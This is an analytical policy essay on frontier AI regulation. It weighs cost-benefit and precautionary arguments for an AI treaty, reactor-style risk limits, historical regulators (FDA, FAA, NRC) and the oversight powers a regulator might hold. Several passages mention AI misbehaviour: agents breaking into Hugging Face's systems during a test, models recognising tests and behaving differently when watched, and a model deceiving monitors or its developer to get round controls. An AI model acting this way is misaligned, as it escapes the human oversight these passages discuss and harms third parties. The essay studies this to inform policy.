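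Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied cost-benefit analysis to human extinction before the present debate, in the 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner examined asteroid impacts, climate change, bioterrorism and a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, and concluded that all four deserved more attention. Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, which a hostile review from the libertarian Mises Institute treated as proof that the method was absurd. That figure is less than $100,000 for each person then alive. At that value, the treaty in the example would have to lower the risk by two percentage points rather than 0.15, so the value assigned to each life can decide the result.

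The philosophers Shulman and Thornley make a more recent version of the argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They expect a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more. On average, that would save 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year, because the benefit may come only after ten years, reduces this to $646 billion. The benefit exceeds the cost even if the government ignores the benefits to foreigners, and about 80% of it goes to Americans already alive.

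The weakest step in Shulman and Thornley's argument is the estimate that their package would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems reasonable, but it is a guess. The AI part of the package is also modest, at no more than $10 billion for research on safety and governance, so their argument supports spending on safety much more directly than it supports a treaty restricting AI.

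Governments can't judge each catastrophe entirely on its own. According to the American Economic Association's summary of research by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, how much people decide to pay to avoid one disaster depends on the other disasters they face. A treaty that would be worth paying 1% of output for by itself may not be worth that price to a world already paying to prevent pandemics and nuclear war.

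### Do tiny probabilities of vast losses justify anything?

If the loss is large enough, the rule seems to require any sacrifice for even the smallest reduction in risk. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a reward tomorrow so large that even a tiny chance that the promise is honest outweighs the money.

The objection is weak when the calculation counts only people now alive, because their deaths would be a vast but finite loss. In the example, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth $8 billion, less than a thousandth of the treaty's cost.

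The case for acting is much stronger when the calculation includes future generations. Counting a trillion future people would multiply the loss about 125 times and lower the break-even figure to roughly 0.001 points. Larger population estimates would lower it much further. Shulman and Thornley accept that this reasoning would impose extreme burdens on people today for minuscule reductions in risk. They conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on it because voters would reject the burdens. They also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more prevention.

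Counting more future lives also makes the treaty's own dangers more serious, because if it led to a permanent tyranny, it would destroy the future it was supposed to protect. As the value placed on the future grows, the treaty's direct cost matters less, until all that matters is whether the treaty lowers or raises the total risk of existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions would probably raise it. If they are right, counting more future lives strengthens the case against the treaty.

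Some probabilities are small enough to ignore. Around 2000, physicists considered whether a new particle collider might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into matter like themselves. One group used astronomical evidence to show that the probability was below 2 in 100 million. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that, with six billion people alive, this limit still allowed for 120 deaths on average (Kent 2002). But Gary Feldman, a Harvard physicist, told The Harvard Crimson that the risk was so close to zero that weighing it against the benefits was no help.

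Kent and Feldman may both be right. Kent was criticising people who relied on the astronomical limit alone, but physicists also had well-tested theories that gave them reason to rule out the disaster. Nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI, so a very low estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is much less secure than a very low estimate of the risk from a collider.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to investigate AI risk on fairly weak evidence, but it doesn't settle which remedy a government should choose, since remedies can also fail badly.

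### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using a probability in the calculation, because they think nobody can give a trustworthy one. The break-even figure makes this less of a problem, because a government only needs to judge whether a treaty is likely to lower the risk by more than 0.15 points, though even that may be impossible.

The best-known rule for such situations is the precautionary principle, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two of its several versions. Governments agreed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further. They wanted precautions whenever an activity threatened health or the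 environment, even if science had not fully established cause and effect, and they did not require the measures to be cost-effective.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strongest versions of the principle as paralysing, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A strong version would forbid developing AI, since it might cause a catastrophe, but would also forbid a treaty to stop its development, since that might start a war or delay cures for diseases.

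*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends a narrower rule, under which governments should take precautions against worst-case outcomes that would be catastrophic. One reason is that people sometimes underestimate how much it is worth to avoid a small chance of an enormous loss. Another is that leaders have a political incentive to delay when the costs come at once and the benefits come long after they have left office. Sunstein also distinguishes risk, where people can estimate probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't.

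Under uncertainty, a government might use the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls this a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive in a few situations, including some where nobody can assign probabilities. A later paper by Sunstein, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, names AI as a possible example. (The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction between risk and uncertainty.)

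Under maximin, a government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would choose a treaty if the worst outcome of doing nothing were human extinction and the worst outcome of the treaty were only an expensive mistake. The rule gives no clear answer if the treaty could end in nuclear war or permanent tyranny. The government would then have to judge which disaster was more likely, although maximin is meant to work without such judgements.

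### When waiting pays

A government can also put off the decision until it knows more, as The Economist proposed for treaties. Waiting avoids a treaty that turns out to be unnecessary, but the government may miss its chance to act if the danger is real.

Suppose, as another illustration, that there is a one-in-five chance the danger is real, and that a treaty costs $12 trillion either way. If the danger is real, signing the treaty in time lowers the probability of extinction by two percentage points, which is worth $160 trillion at the values used earlier. Otherwise, the treaty achieves nothing.

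Signing now is worth one-fifth of $160 trillion, minus $12 trillion, or $20 trillion on average. A government that waits signs only after a clear warning. Let w be the chance that, if the danger is real, a warning comes while a treaty can still work. The value of waiting is

w × 1/5 × ($160 trillion − $12 trillion) = w × $29.6 trillion

This is more than $20 trillion only if w is above 68%, so waiting is the better choice only if a clear warning is likely to arrive in time.

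The stronger the evidence of danger that governments already have, the higher w must be to justify waiting. If the chance that the danger is real is one in ten, waiting is the better choice when w is above 27%. If the chance is one in two, w must be above 92%.

Governments can also improve their chance of receiving a warning and being ready for it. Suppose that spending $100 billion on testing, monitoring and preparing a treaty raises that chance, w, from 50% to 80%. The value of waiting then rises from $14.8 trillion to about $23.7 trillion, which makes waiting better than signing now. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends this approach for irreversible harms whose size and likelihood regulators don't know. He says they should buy an "option" by paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later.

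The Economist's proposal for a CERN-like body to look for evidence follows the same logic. Without such preparation, waiting for evidence to emerge would be a gamble on w. That gamble looks poor because models are getting better at recognising tests, which may hide the most important evidence. Treaties also usually take years to negotiate, and warnings can be ambiguous, as the break-in at Hugging Face was.

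People can also ignore a warning. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that this record contributed to people neglecting safety warnings. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights, and some of them opposed the launch.

If AI changes society over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, smaller failures will probably come first, so governments will have a high chance of a timely warning. Requiring only plausible evidence would also give them more time to act, because such evidence should appear earlier than proof. Governments that waited for the "hard scientific evidence" that Afina and Lewis found missing would run a much greater risk of acting too late.

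### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Much of the recent argument about standards of evidence began with SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. In September 2024, shortly before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, 17 researchers published a general statement on AI policy, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

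"A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" (2024) recommends that researchers concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. It also proposes a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a particular dangerous capability, with suitable responses. People who disagree about whether something will happen could still agree in advance on what to do if it does.

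Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to publish it. Their lawyers advise staff against writing down dangers, since the documents could help someone sue. If governments won't require disclosure until they have evidence, and the evidence depends on disclosure, they will get neither.

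Casper and colleagues' solution distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, as nutrition labels do. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, although not always a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

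The decision rule supports this distinction. In the earlier example, a reporting duty that costs $1 billion over ten years breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about one in eight million, before counting any reduction in ordinary harms. A treaty that halts training needs a reduction more than ten thousand times as large. By this reasoning, evidence far too weak to justify a halt could be enough for a regulator to start collecting information. A regulator with the power to refuse licences would need stronger evidence than one that only collects information, and a treaty that only required governments to exchange information would need weaker evidence than a halt.

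Casper and colleagues also compare demands for evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. They show statements from the three debates with the topic removed, and the statements are hard to tell apart. They report that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

Those ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also incomplete. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the industry was disputing strong evidence. There is no equivalent body of evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The comparison works better as a warning about the future, because if nobody defines how much evidence is enough, people can demand more each time new evidence arrives.

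In practice the two groups support fairly similar policies. Bommasani and colleagues also favoured incident reporting, more transparency and possibly a register of capable models. They wanted more research on which models such rules should cover, because no solid evidence supported the existing training-compute thresholds. Casper and colleagues reply that a badly placed threshold for registration would only cause some unnecessary paperwork. That is a good argument when a rule only requires registration, but not when it stops a company from training a model.

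*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, moved the two positions closer together. Because the science of testing AI is immature, the report defines evidence to include systematic analysis of how technologies developed in the past, as well as experimental results. It also recommends policies that generate evidence for later decisions.

### Risk levels that governments tolerate elsewhere

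Governments could also copy a standard from a dangerous industry. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that has proposed an AI treaty, suggested in TIME in 2024 that developers should show that a model's risk of causing loss of control is below, "say, 0.002% per year". It described this as the threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors.

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy, reactor accidents should increase nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident or from cancer by no more than 0.1%. The commission's staff apply this policy using benchmarks of one accident that damages the reactor core in 10,000 years of operation (0.01% a year) and one large early release of radioactivity in 100,000 years (0.001% a year). The suggested figure for AI lies between these two benchmarks.

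The same probability is much more serious for AI because the possible loss is so much larger. If loss of control killed everyone, a risk of 0.002% a year would amount to 160,000 deaths a year on average. That risk is also a thousand times the upper bound that Kent found insufficiently reassuring for the collider. If the 0.002% limit applied to each model separately, 50 models at the limit could together create a risk of about 0.1% a year. Under Price's principle, the limit should be much lower, although AI's benefits might justify accepting more risk than a physics experiment does.

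Nobody can yet show that an AI model meets any such figure. Reactor engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and trace how each could lead to damage. They know from experience how often pumps and valves fail, so they can combine these rates into an estimate for the whole plant and compare it with the accident record. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. That rate, about one in 4,000, is worse than the American benchmark.

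AI developers have no comparable list of the ways control could fail, and no failure rates for them. Their safeguards may not fail independently either. A model capable of deceiving one monitor might deceive the others, and thousands of copies of a model share the same faults. Observation alone would take too long to establish safety. An evaluator would need about 150,000 model-years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below 0.002%, and developers replace their models within months or a few years. Even that record would be poor evidence of safety if the model behaved well only while it was weak or under observation.

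Developers could still use a numerical limit as a safety target. But if it were a legal condition, regulators would have to either block every advanced model or rely on numbers that were mostly guesswork.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have sometimes signed treaties before the science was settled. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed a clear loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, much worse than existing models had predicted.

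In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists were still debating whether CFCs, air movements or solar activity had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The research flights that provided the decisive measurements were still under way when the negotiators met. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists confirmed that CFCs were the main cause, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

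CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for decades or longer, so governments that waited for proof would have had to live with the damage long afterwards. The Montreal Protocol required them to review its limits regularly in light of new science, so they could start with a partial cut and deepen it later. This made the first step cheaper and easier to accept.

The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for acting without certainty, but the evidence behind it was stronger than the evidence that AI could cause human extinction. Laboratory experiments had shown how chlorine destroys ozone, and scientists had measured CFCs in the air. They were unsure how large the damage would be, but they had good reason to think lower emissions would reduce it. The expected costs were also low compared with the benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency had calculated that preventing skin cancer deaths alone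 would be worth far more than replacing CFCs would cost. DuPont, the largest producer, had also come to support international limits.

It is uncertain how dangerous AI is and how much a treaty would reduce the danger. A treaty could still follow the Montreal Protocol by starting with modest limits and setting dates to review them. Its supporters would have to show, as the ozone scientists could, that the limits would make a catastrophe less likely.

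## When has a technology been given its own regulator?

The United States gave drugs, aircraft and nuclear power their own regulators without any evidence that these technologies could wipe out humanity. Accidents that each killed a little over a hundred people helped push major drug and aviation laws through Congress. Nuclear power got an independent regulator because the existing regulator also promoted the technology.

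### Drugs

At the start of the twentieth century, American companies could sell almost any mixture as a medicine. Members of Congress introduced more than 100 food and drug bills in the 25 years after 1880, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. Congress did not pass a general law until 1906, after revelations about filthy meat-packing plants, poisonous preservatives and worthless "cures". It banned interstate trade in adulterated or misleadingly labelled food and drugs, but did not let officials check a drug before it went on sale. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law covered false statements about a drug's ingredients, but not false claims about what the drug could cure.

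The agency enforcing the law, which took the name Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1930, asked for a new law to replace it in 1933. The bill was still stuck in Congress in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity.

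Selling Elixir Sulfanilamide was legal. The FDA could seize the stock only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had read "solution", the agency would have had no power to act. Inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, and the rest killed 107 people, many of them children.

Congress passed the stalled bill in 1938, with a new requirement that companies show that a drug was safe before selling it. The FDA also gained clear authority to inspect factories. But a company could start selling 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected, as Clarke explains in *50 Years*.

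The next change followed thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, refused to approve it because the company's data did not support its safety claims. In 1961 reports began to link the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. About 20,000 Americans had taken the unapproved drug, in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes as an unregulated clinical trial.

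A 1962 law tightened control of such trials and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also reversed the default, so that nobody could sell a new drug until the FDA had actively approved it. In 1966 the FDA commissioned a review of the effectiveness of 4,000 drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone.

### Aviation

Aviation companies asked to be regulated. In the 1920s fatal accidents were routine, and industry leaders believed that commercial flying could not reach its potential unless the federal government improved safety, according to the FAA's *Brief History*. The Air Commerce Act of 1926, passed before most Americans had ever flown, made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, setting traffic rules and fostering the industry.

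Congress created a separate aviation authority in 1938, after crashes that killed a famous football coach and a senator, but President Franklin Roosevelt split it in two in 1940. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. American air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, and little had changed to prevent such collisions. In May 1957 a report by Edward Curtis, a presidential adviser, proposed creating an independent aviation agency by 1959. *Air Law*, a legal commentary on the resulting act, attributes Congress's urgency to two more collisions in 1958, both between military and civilian aircraft.

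Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill that May, and President Dwight Eisenhower signed it in August. The new Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), took charge of civil aviation safety and of airspace that civilian and military aircraft shared. It required cockpit voice recorders in 1964, and in 1967 it required aircraft that passengers could evacuate within 90 seconds. Flying became far safer over the following decades, although better engines and navigation also contributed.

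### Nuclear power

Nuclear power had a dedicated regulator before it had an industry. Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to manage atomic energy for military and civilian purposes, and opened the way to commercial reactors in 1954. The AEC then had to encourage companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe.

During the 1960s, critics accused the US Atomic Energy Commission of weak rules on radiation, reactor safety, the siting of plants and environmental protection. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that one agency should promote it and another should regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Gerald Ford signed the law splitting the commission that October. The NRC and a separate energy research agency both opened on 19 January 1975, according to the official historians Wellock and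 Boyle (2025).

The main reason for creating the NRC was a conflict of interest, not a deadly accident at a commercial reactor. The accidents now associated with American nuclear power came later. Two months after the NRC opened, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island followed in 1979.

### What the cases have in common

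In July 2026 The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* observed that new rules often result from disasters, and that AI had not yet caused one. Its examples included the Federal Reserve, which Congress created after the financial panic of 1907.

Disasters influenced the timing of these laws more than their content. The 1938 drug bill was five years old when it passed, and the Curtis report had already recommended an aviation agency. Senator Estes Kefauver had called for tighter drug laws two years before thalidomide made them popular. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the old safety rules, yet the 1962 law is best known for requiring proof that drugs work. Politicians who want an AI regulator therefore have a reason to draft a good law before an accident, because Congress may pass whatever bill is ready when one happens.

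Such an accident may well happen. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey thought an AI disaster with dozens of deaths or enormous costs was more likely than not by 2050.

Deaths alone don't explain why these technologies got specialised regulators, since ordinary courts and police also deal with deaths. Four other conditions recur:

- **Compensation cannot undo the harm.** Damages can't bring back a poisoned child, and a company may be unable to pay for a large accident.
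- **Buyers cannot judge safety.** Parents could not taste the poison in a raspberry-flavoured syrup, and passengers can't inspect an aircraft.
- **Judging safety takes expertise that general agencies lack.** Somebody has to understand toxicology, aircraft structures or reactor physics.
- **The activity falls between existing agencies.** Before 1958, for example, no single body controlled civilian and military aircraft in the same airspace.

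The nuclear case fits the last condition least well. The AEC had all the authority it needed, but its duty to promote reactors gave it a reason not to use that authority.

### Frontier models

Frontier models meet all four conditions, at least in part. Developers could compensate the victims of many cyberattacks, but not those of a pandemic that a terrorist had designed with a model's help. A business can test whether a model writes good code, but has no practical way to check for hidden goals or dangerous knowledge. The business may not care about these risks either, because the victims are often outsiders. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in.

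AI expertise is scarce outside the industry. The Economist notes that government institutes in Britain and the United States have some, but that the private sector has more.

Events in June 2026 suggest that frontier models also fall between existing American agencies. The government used export controls to restrict the release of Fable, an Anthropic model. According to The Economist, these were "the only lever available" to the administration. The controls applied only to non-Americans, but Anthropic decided that it could comply only by blocking everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic had adjusted the model's safeguards. That month, according to a Hoover Institution paper, a presidential order on voluntary model testing had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

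Meeting these conditions is an argument for specialised staff with clear legal powers, who could work inside an existing department. American aviation regulation began in a branch of the Department of Commerce.

### Ordinary uses of AI

The case for a dedicated regulator is much weaker when AI reads medical scans, scores loan applications or sorts job candidates. A lender can reverse a wrongful refusal and pay compensation. A missed cancer is irreversible, but the FDA already regulates diagnostic software. It had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, the first in 1995 (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*). Judging such a device takes knowledge of the disease as well as of AI, and a general AI agency would have to acquire that medical knowledge from scratch.

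The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) points out that industrial countries never put all uses of electricity under one regulator, even though it is dangerous. They wrote separate rules for house wiring and toasters. A "Department of Electricity" founded in 1900 would have had to understand everything from telephones to aeroplanes.

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argues for a central agency. The same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and two agencies could treat it differently or fail to share what they had learned. Existing agencies may also lack the will to act. Tutt cites Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, who argued for a consumer finance regulator because bank regulators had little interest in using their authority to protect borrowers, and the Federal Trade Commission, which was interested, lacked the authority.

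That is a good reason to look for gaps, such as companion chatbots, which have no obvious regulator. But governments can fill a gap without requiring one body to approve every use of AI. They can give an existing agency new powers, and a small central team could supply technical advice to all the agencies.

### Would drug-style approval suit AI?

Creating a regulator doesn't mean adopting pre-approval. The FDA and its predecessor enforced the 1906 law for three decades without it.

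More than five years before ChatGPT, Tutt proposed an agency that would approve some algorithms before their release. The agency would mostly set standards and require disclosure, but for the most complex and dangerous algorithms, a company would also have to show that its product was safe and effective for its intended use. The agency could attach conditions to its approval, such as allowing a company to sell driving software only for use on motorways. Tutt argues for this treatment because these algorithms are hard for non-experts to assess, responsibility for their errors is hard to trace, and some can do grave harm.

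Tutt's main evidence is that Congress repeatedly waited for a public health crisis before giving the FDA more powers. Tutt wants an AI agency in place before the equivalent crisis, and warns that algorithms may go from "too soon" to regulate to "too late" almost at once. But most of Tutt's examples, such as driving, surgery and running a power grid, are tasks with a recognisable standard of success, whereas a frontier model has no single task to be judged on.

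*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) dealt with that kind of model. Its 24 authors, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly. They wanted safety standards and reporting duties first. They considered licences justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk.

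Guha and colleagues are more sceptical. They doubt that regulators could write licensing criteria, find enough technical staff or stop developers, especially those outside the United States, from building and releasing models without a licence. A single licensing body might also duplicate the work of agencies that already understand medicine or finance. They add that controls on laboratories and materials might do more good than controls on AI models, because Wikipedia contained much the same pointers on creating a pandemic as chatbots gave in a widely reported 2023 study. That comparison is dated now that models have improved, but controlling laboratories is still sensible however AI develops.

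The two groups disagree more about whether governments can build the necessary tests and institutions than about the goal. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours approving frontier models before release and lists groundwork that governments should do before they start.

### What an approval system needs

An approval system needs a defined product, a test that predicts harm, and a point at which the regulator can say no.

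A drug is a fixed compound with a stated dose and use. A trained model is a fixed file, so a regulator can likewise identify exactly which version it has approved, but the model's behaviour depends on what people connect to it. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it has hacking tools and can run thousands of copies of itself. Developers also update their products often, so the regulator has to decide which changes require a new application. The FDA has explored approving a range of future updates to medical devices in advance. Regulators could also license developers instead of individual models, as governments do with banks.

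Testing is the hardest part. A few simple animal tests would have revealed that Massengill's elixir was deadly. For AI with a narrow task, regulators can at least define the right measurement. Tutt suggests that a self-driving car should be as safe per mile as a typical vehicle driven in 2012. American roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles that year, so a developer's cars would have to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. Regulators can learn sooner from more common events, such as crashes that cause injuries.

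Frontier models have no equivalent measurement. Nobody knows all the ways people will use a model, and it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A regulator could still refuse a model that failed a test, for instance by giving effective help with a biological weapon, but it could not treat a pass as proof of safety. Official approval might also make customers more confident than the evidence justified.

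Requiring permission only at public release, as drug companies need before selling a drug, may be too late for AI. Companies use powerful models internally before selling them, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated the problem and suggested that developers might need a licence to build a frontier model as well as to release it. They compared this with the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights. Congress similarly began regulating drug trials as well as sales after Americans took thalidomide as an experimental drug.

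Open-weight models make an early decision more important because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. The FDA, by contrast, recovered nearly 98% of the poisonous elixir because inspectors could trace bottles through sales records. A national regulator also can't stop foreign developers from releasing their own models. The Economist judged in July 2026 that China's best models, most of them open-weight, were only months behind America's. An American regulator's refusal to approve a model might therefore only delay a dangerous capability, although a few months could give defenders time to fix the weaknesses it would exploit.

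### Capture by industry

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Captured regulators can be too lenient, as critics said of the AEC, or impose rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Guha and colleagues are particularly worried about expensive rules. They cite an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.1 billion, and warn that AI licences could concentrate power in a few firms. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* raises the related danger of "check-box certification", where companies complete a formal process that does little for safety.

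An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to capture by the industry because it would depend on a few companies for staff and information. Critics are suspicious because some of those companies have asked for licensing. But an industry's support doesn't prove that a rule is bad; aviation companies asked for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they needed passengers to trust them.

To guard against regulatory capture, Anderljung and colleagues suggest using independent experts, rotating staff, giving smaller developers financial help, and making officials wait before joining companies they regulated. Tutt accepts that a powerful central agency could be captured but thinks divided authority is more likely to produce incoherence and inaction. The AEC's history also suggests that the regulator should not be responsible for promoting a national AI industry.

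### Excessive caution

A regulator can also do harm by refusing too much. Officials who approve a dangerous product can expect public blame, while people who would have benefited from a delayed product may never know what they missed. Critics often cite the NRC as an example of excessive caution. The Spectator reports that many energy analysts blame the slowdown in licensing new American reactors on the centralised authority of the AEC and NRC, and on the bureaucracy and lawsuits that grew around it. The Trump administration has accused the NRC of trying to protect people from "the most remote risks".

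The NRC is probably not the only reason reactor building stalled. Utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. The Spectator also mentions public fear after accidents. The NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but utilities have finished only two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Most of the others failed for commercial reasons. Safety rules can raise the cost of even a licensed reactor, so the NRC may still have contributed, but the stalled building programme is weak evidence against regulators in general.

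Delay could cause an unusual problem with AI. The Economist argues that societies adapt best when improvements arrive gradually. If a regulator held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and what everyone else could do would jump suddenly when the models were eventually released.

Anderljung and colleagues would limit this danger by licensing only the riskiest models. Deadlines would help too, but Congress's experience with drugs shows that what happens when the agency misses a deadline matters as much as the deadline itself. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. The 1962 law gave the agency 180 days and kept a drug off the market unless the agency approved it. Guha and colleagues note that the median review of a standard drug application still took 10.1 months in 2018, down from 2.8 years for all applications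 in 1986–92. They add that researchers have linked the faster reviews to weaker evidence. A ten-month review might be tolerable for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades, but a frontier model could be obsolete before its review ended.

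## What could an AI regulator do, and what oversight exists now?

Proposals for an AI regulator range from an office that collects reports to an agency that can halt a company's research. As of early December 2026, the European Union can make a company withdraw a frontier model from its market, and China requires a security assessment before a chatbot opens to the public. The US government relies mainly on voluntary agreements, though it has also imposed an ad hoc ban.

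### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

Requiring disclosure is the mildest power. A developer must publish a safety framework that sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The regulator can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state laws with rules abroad, describes an emerging consensus on this approach. The approach is weak because developers write the frameworks themselves and can easily comply with vague ones.

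Incident reporting requires the developer to tell the regulator when something goes wrong, usually within a set number of hours or days. Which events must be reported depends on how the law defines an incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, state laws count some events only if they cause actual harm, such as death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so California might count a similar event only if the agents had also deceived their developer to get round its controls.

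In an outside audit, independent experts check a developer's records and tests. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require two kinds of check, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough. A developer with a poor framework could pass the annual audit by following it, but should not satisfy the verifier.

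The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. But it would depend on the developer for business, which would give it a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

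Embedded evaluators work permanently inside a company, as American bank examiners do at the largest banks and nuclear inspectors do at power plants. They can watch a model during training and may notice problems that the company has missed or would rather not report. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) calls for "truly independent monitors" and a law requiring every company to accept them. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers proposed a similar rule in December. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may come to share their outlook, which is one reason the US nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors to new sites after a few years. Evaluators also need to be able to contact someone with the authority to give the company orders.

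Requiring approval before release goes further, but the Institute for Security and Technology warns that it can work only as well as the agency running it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model release. Otherwise, it would have to approve models it had barely examined or make companies wait.

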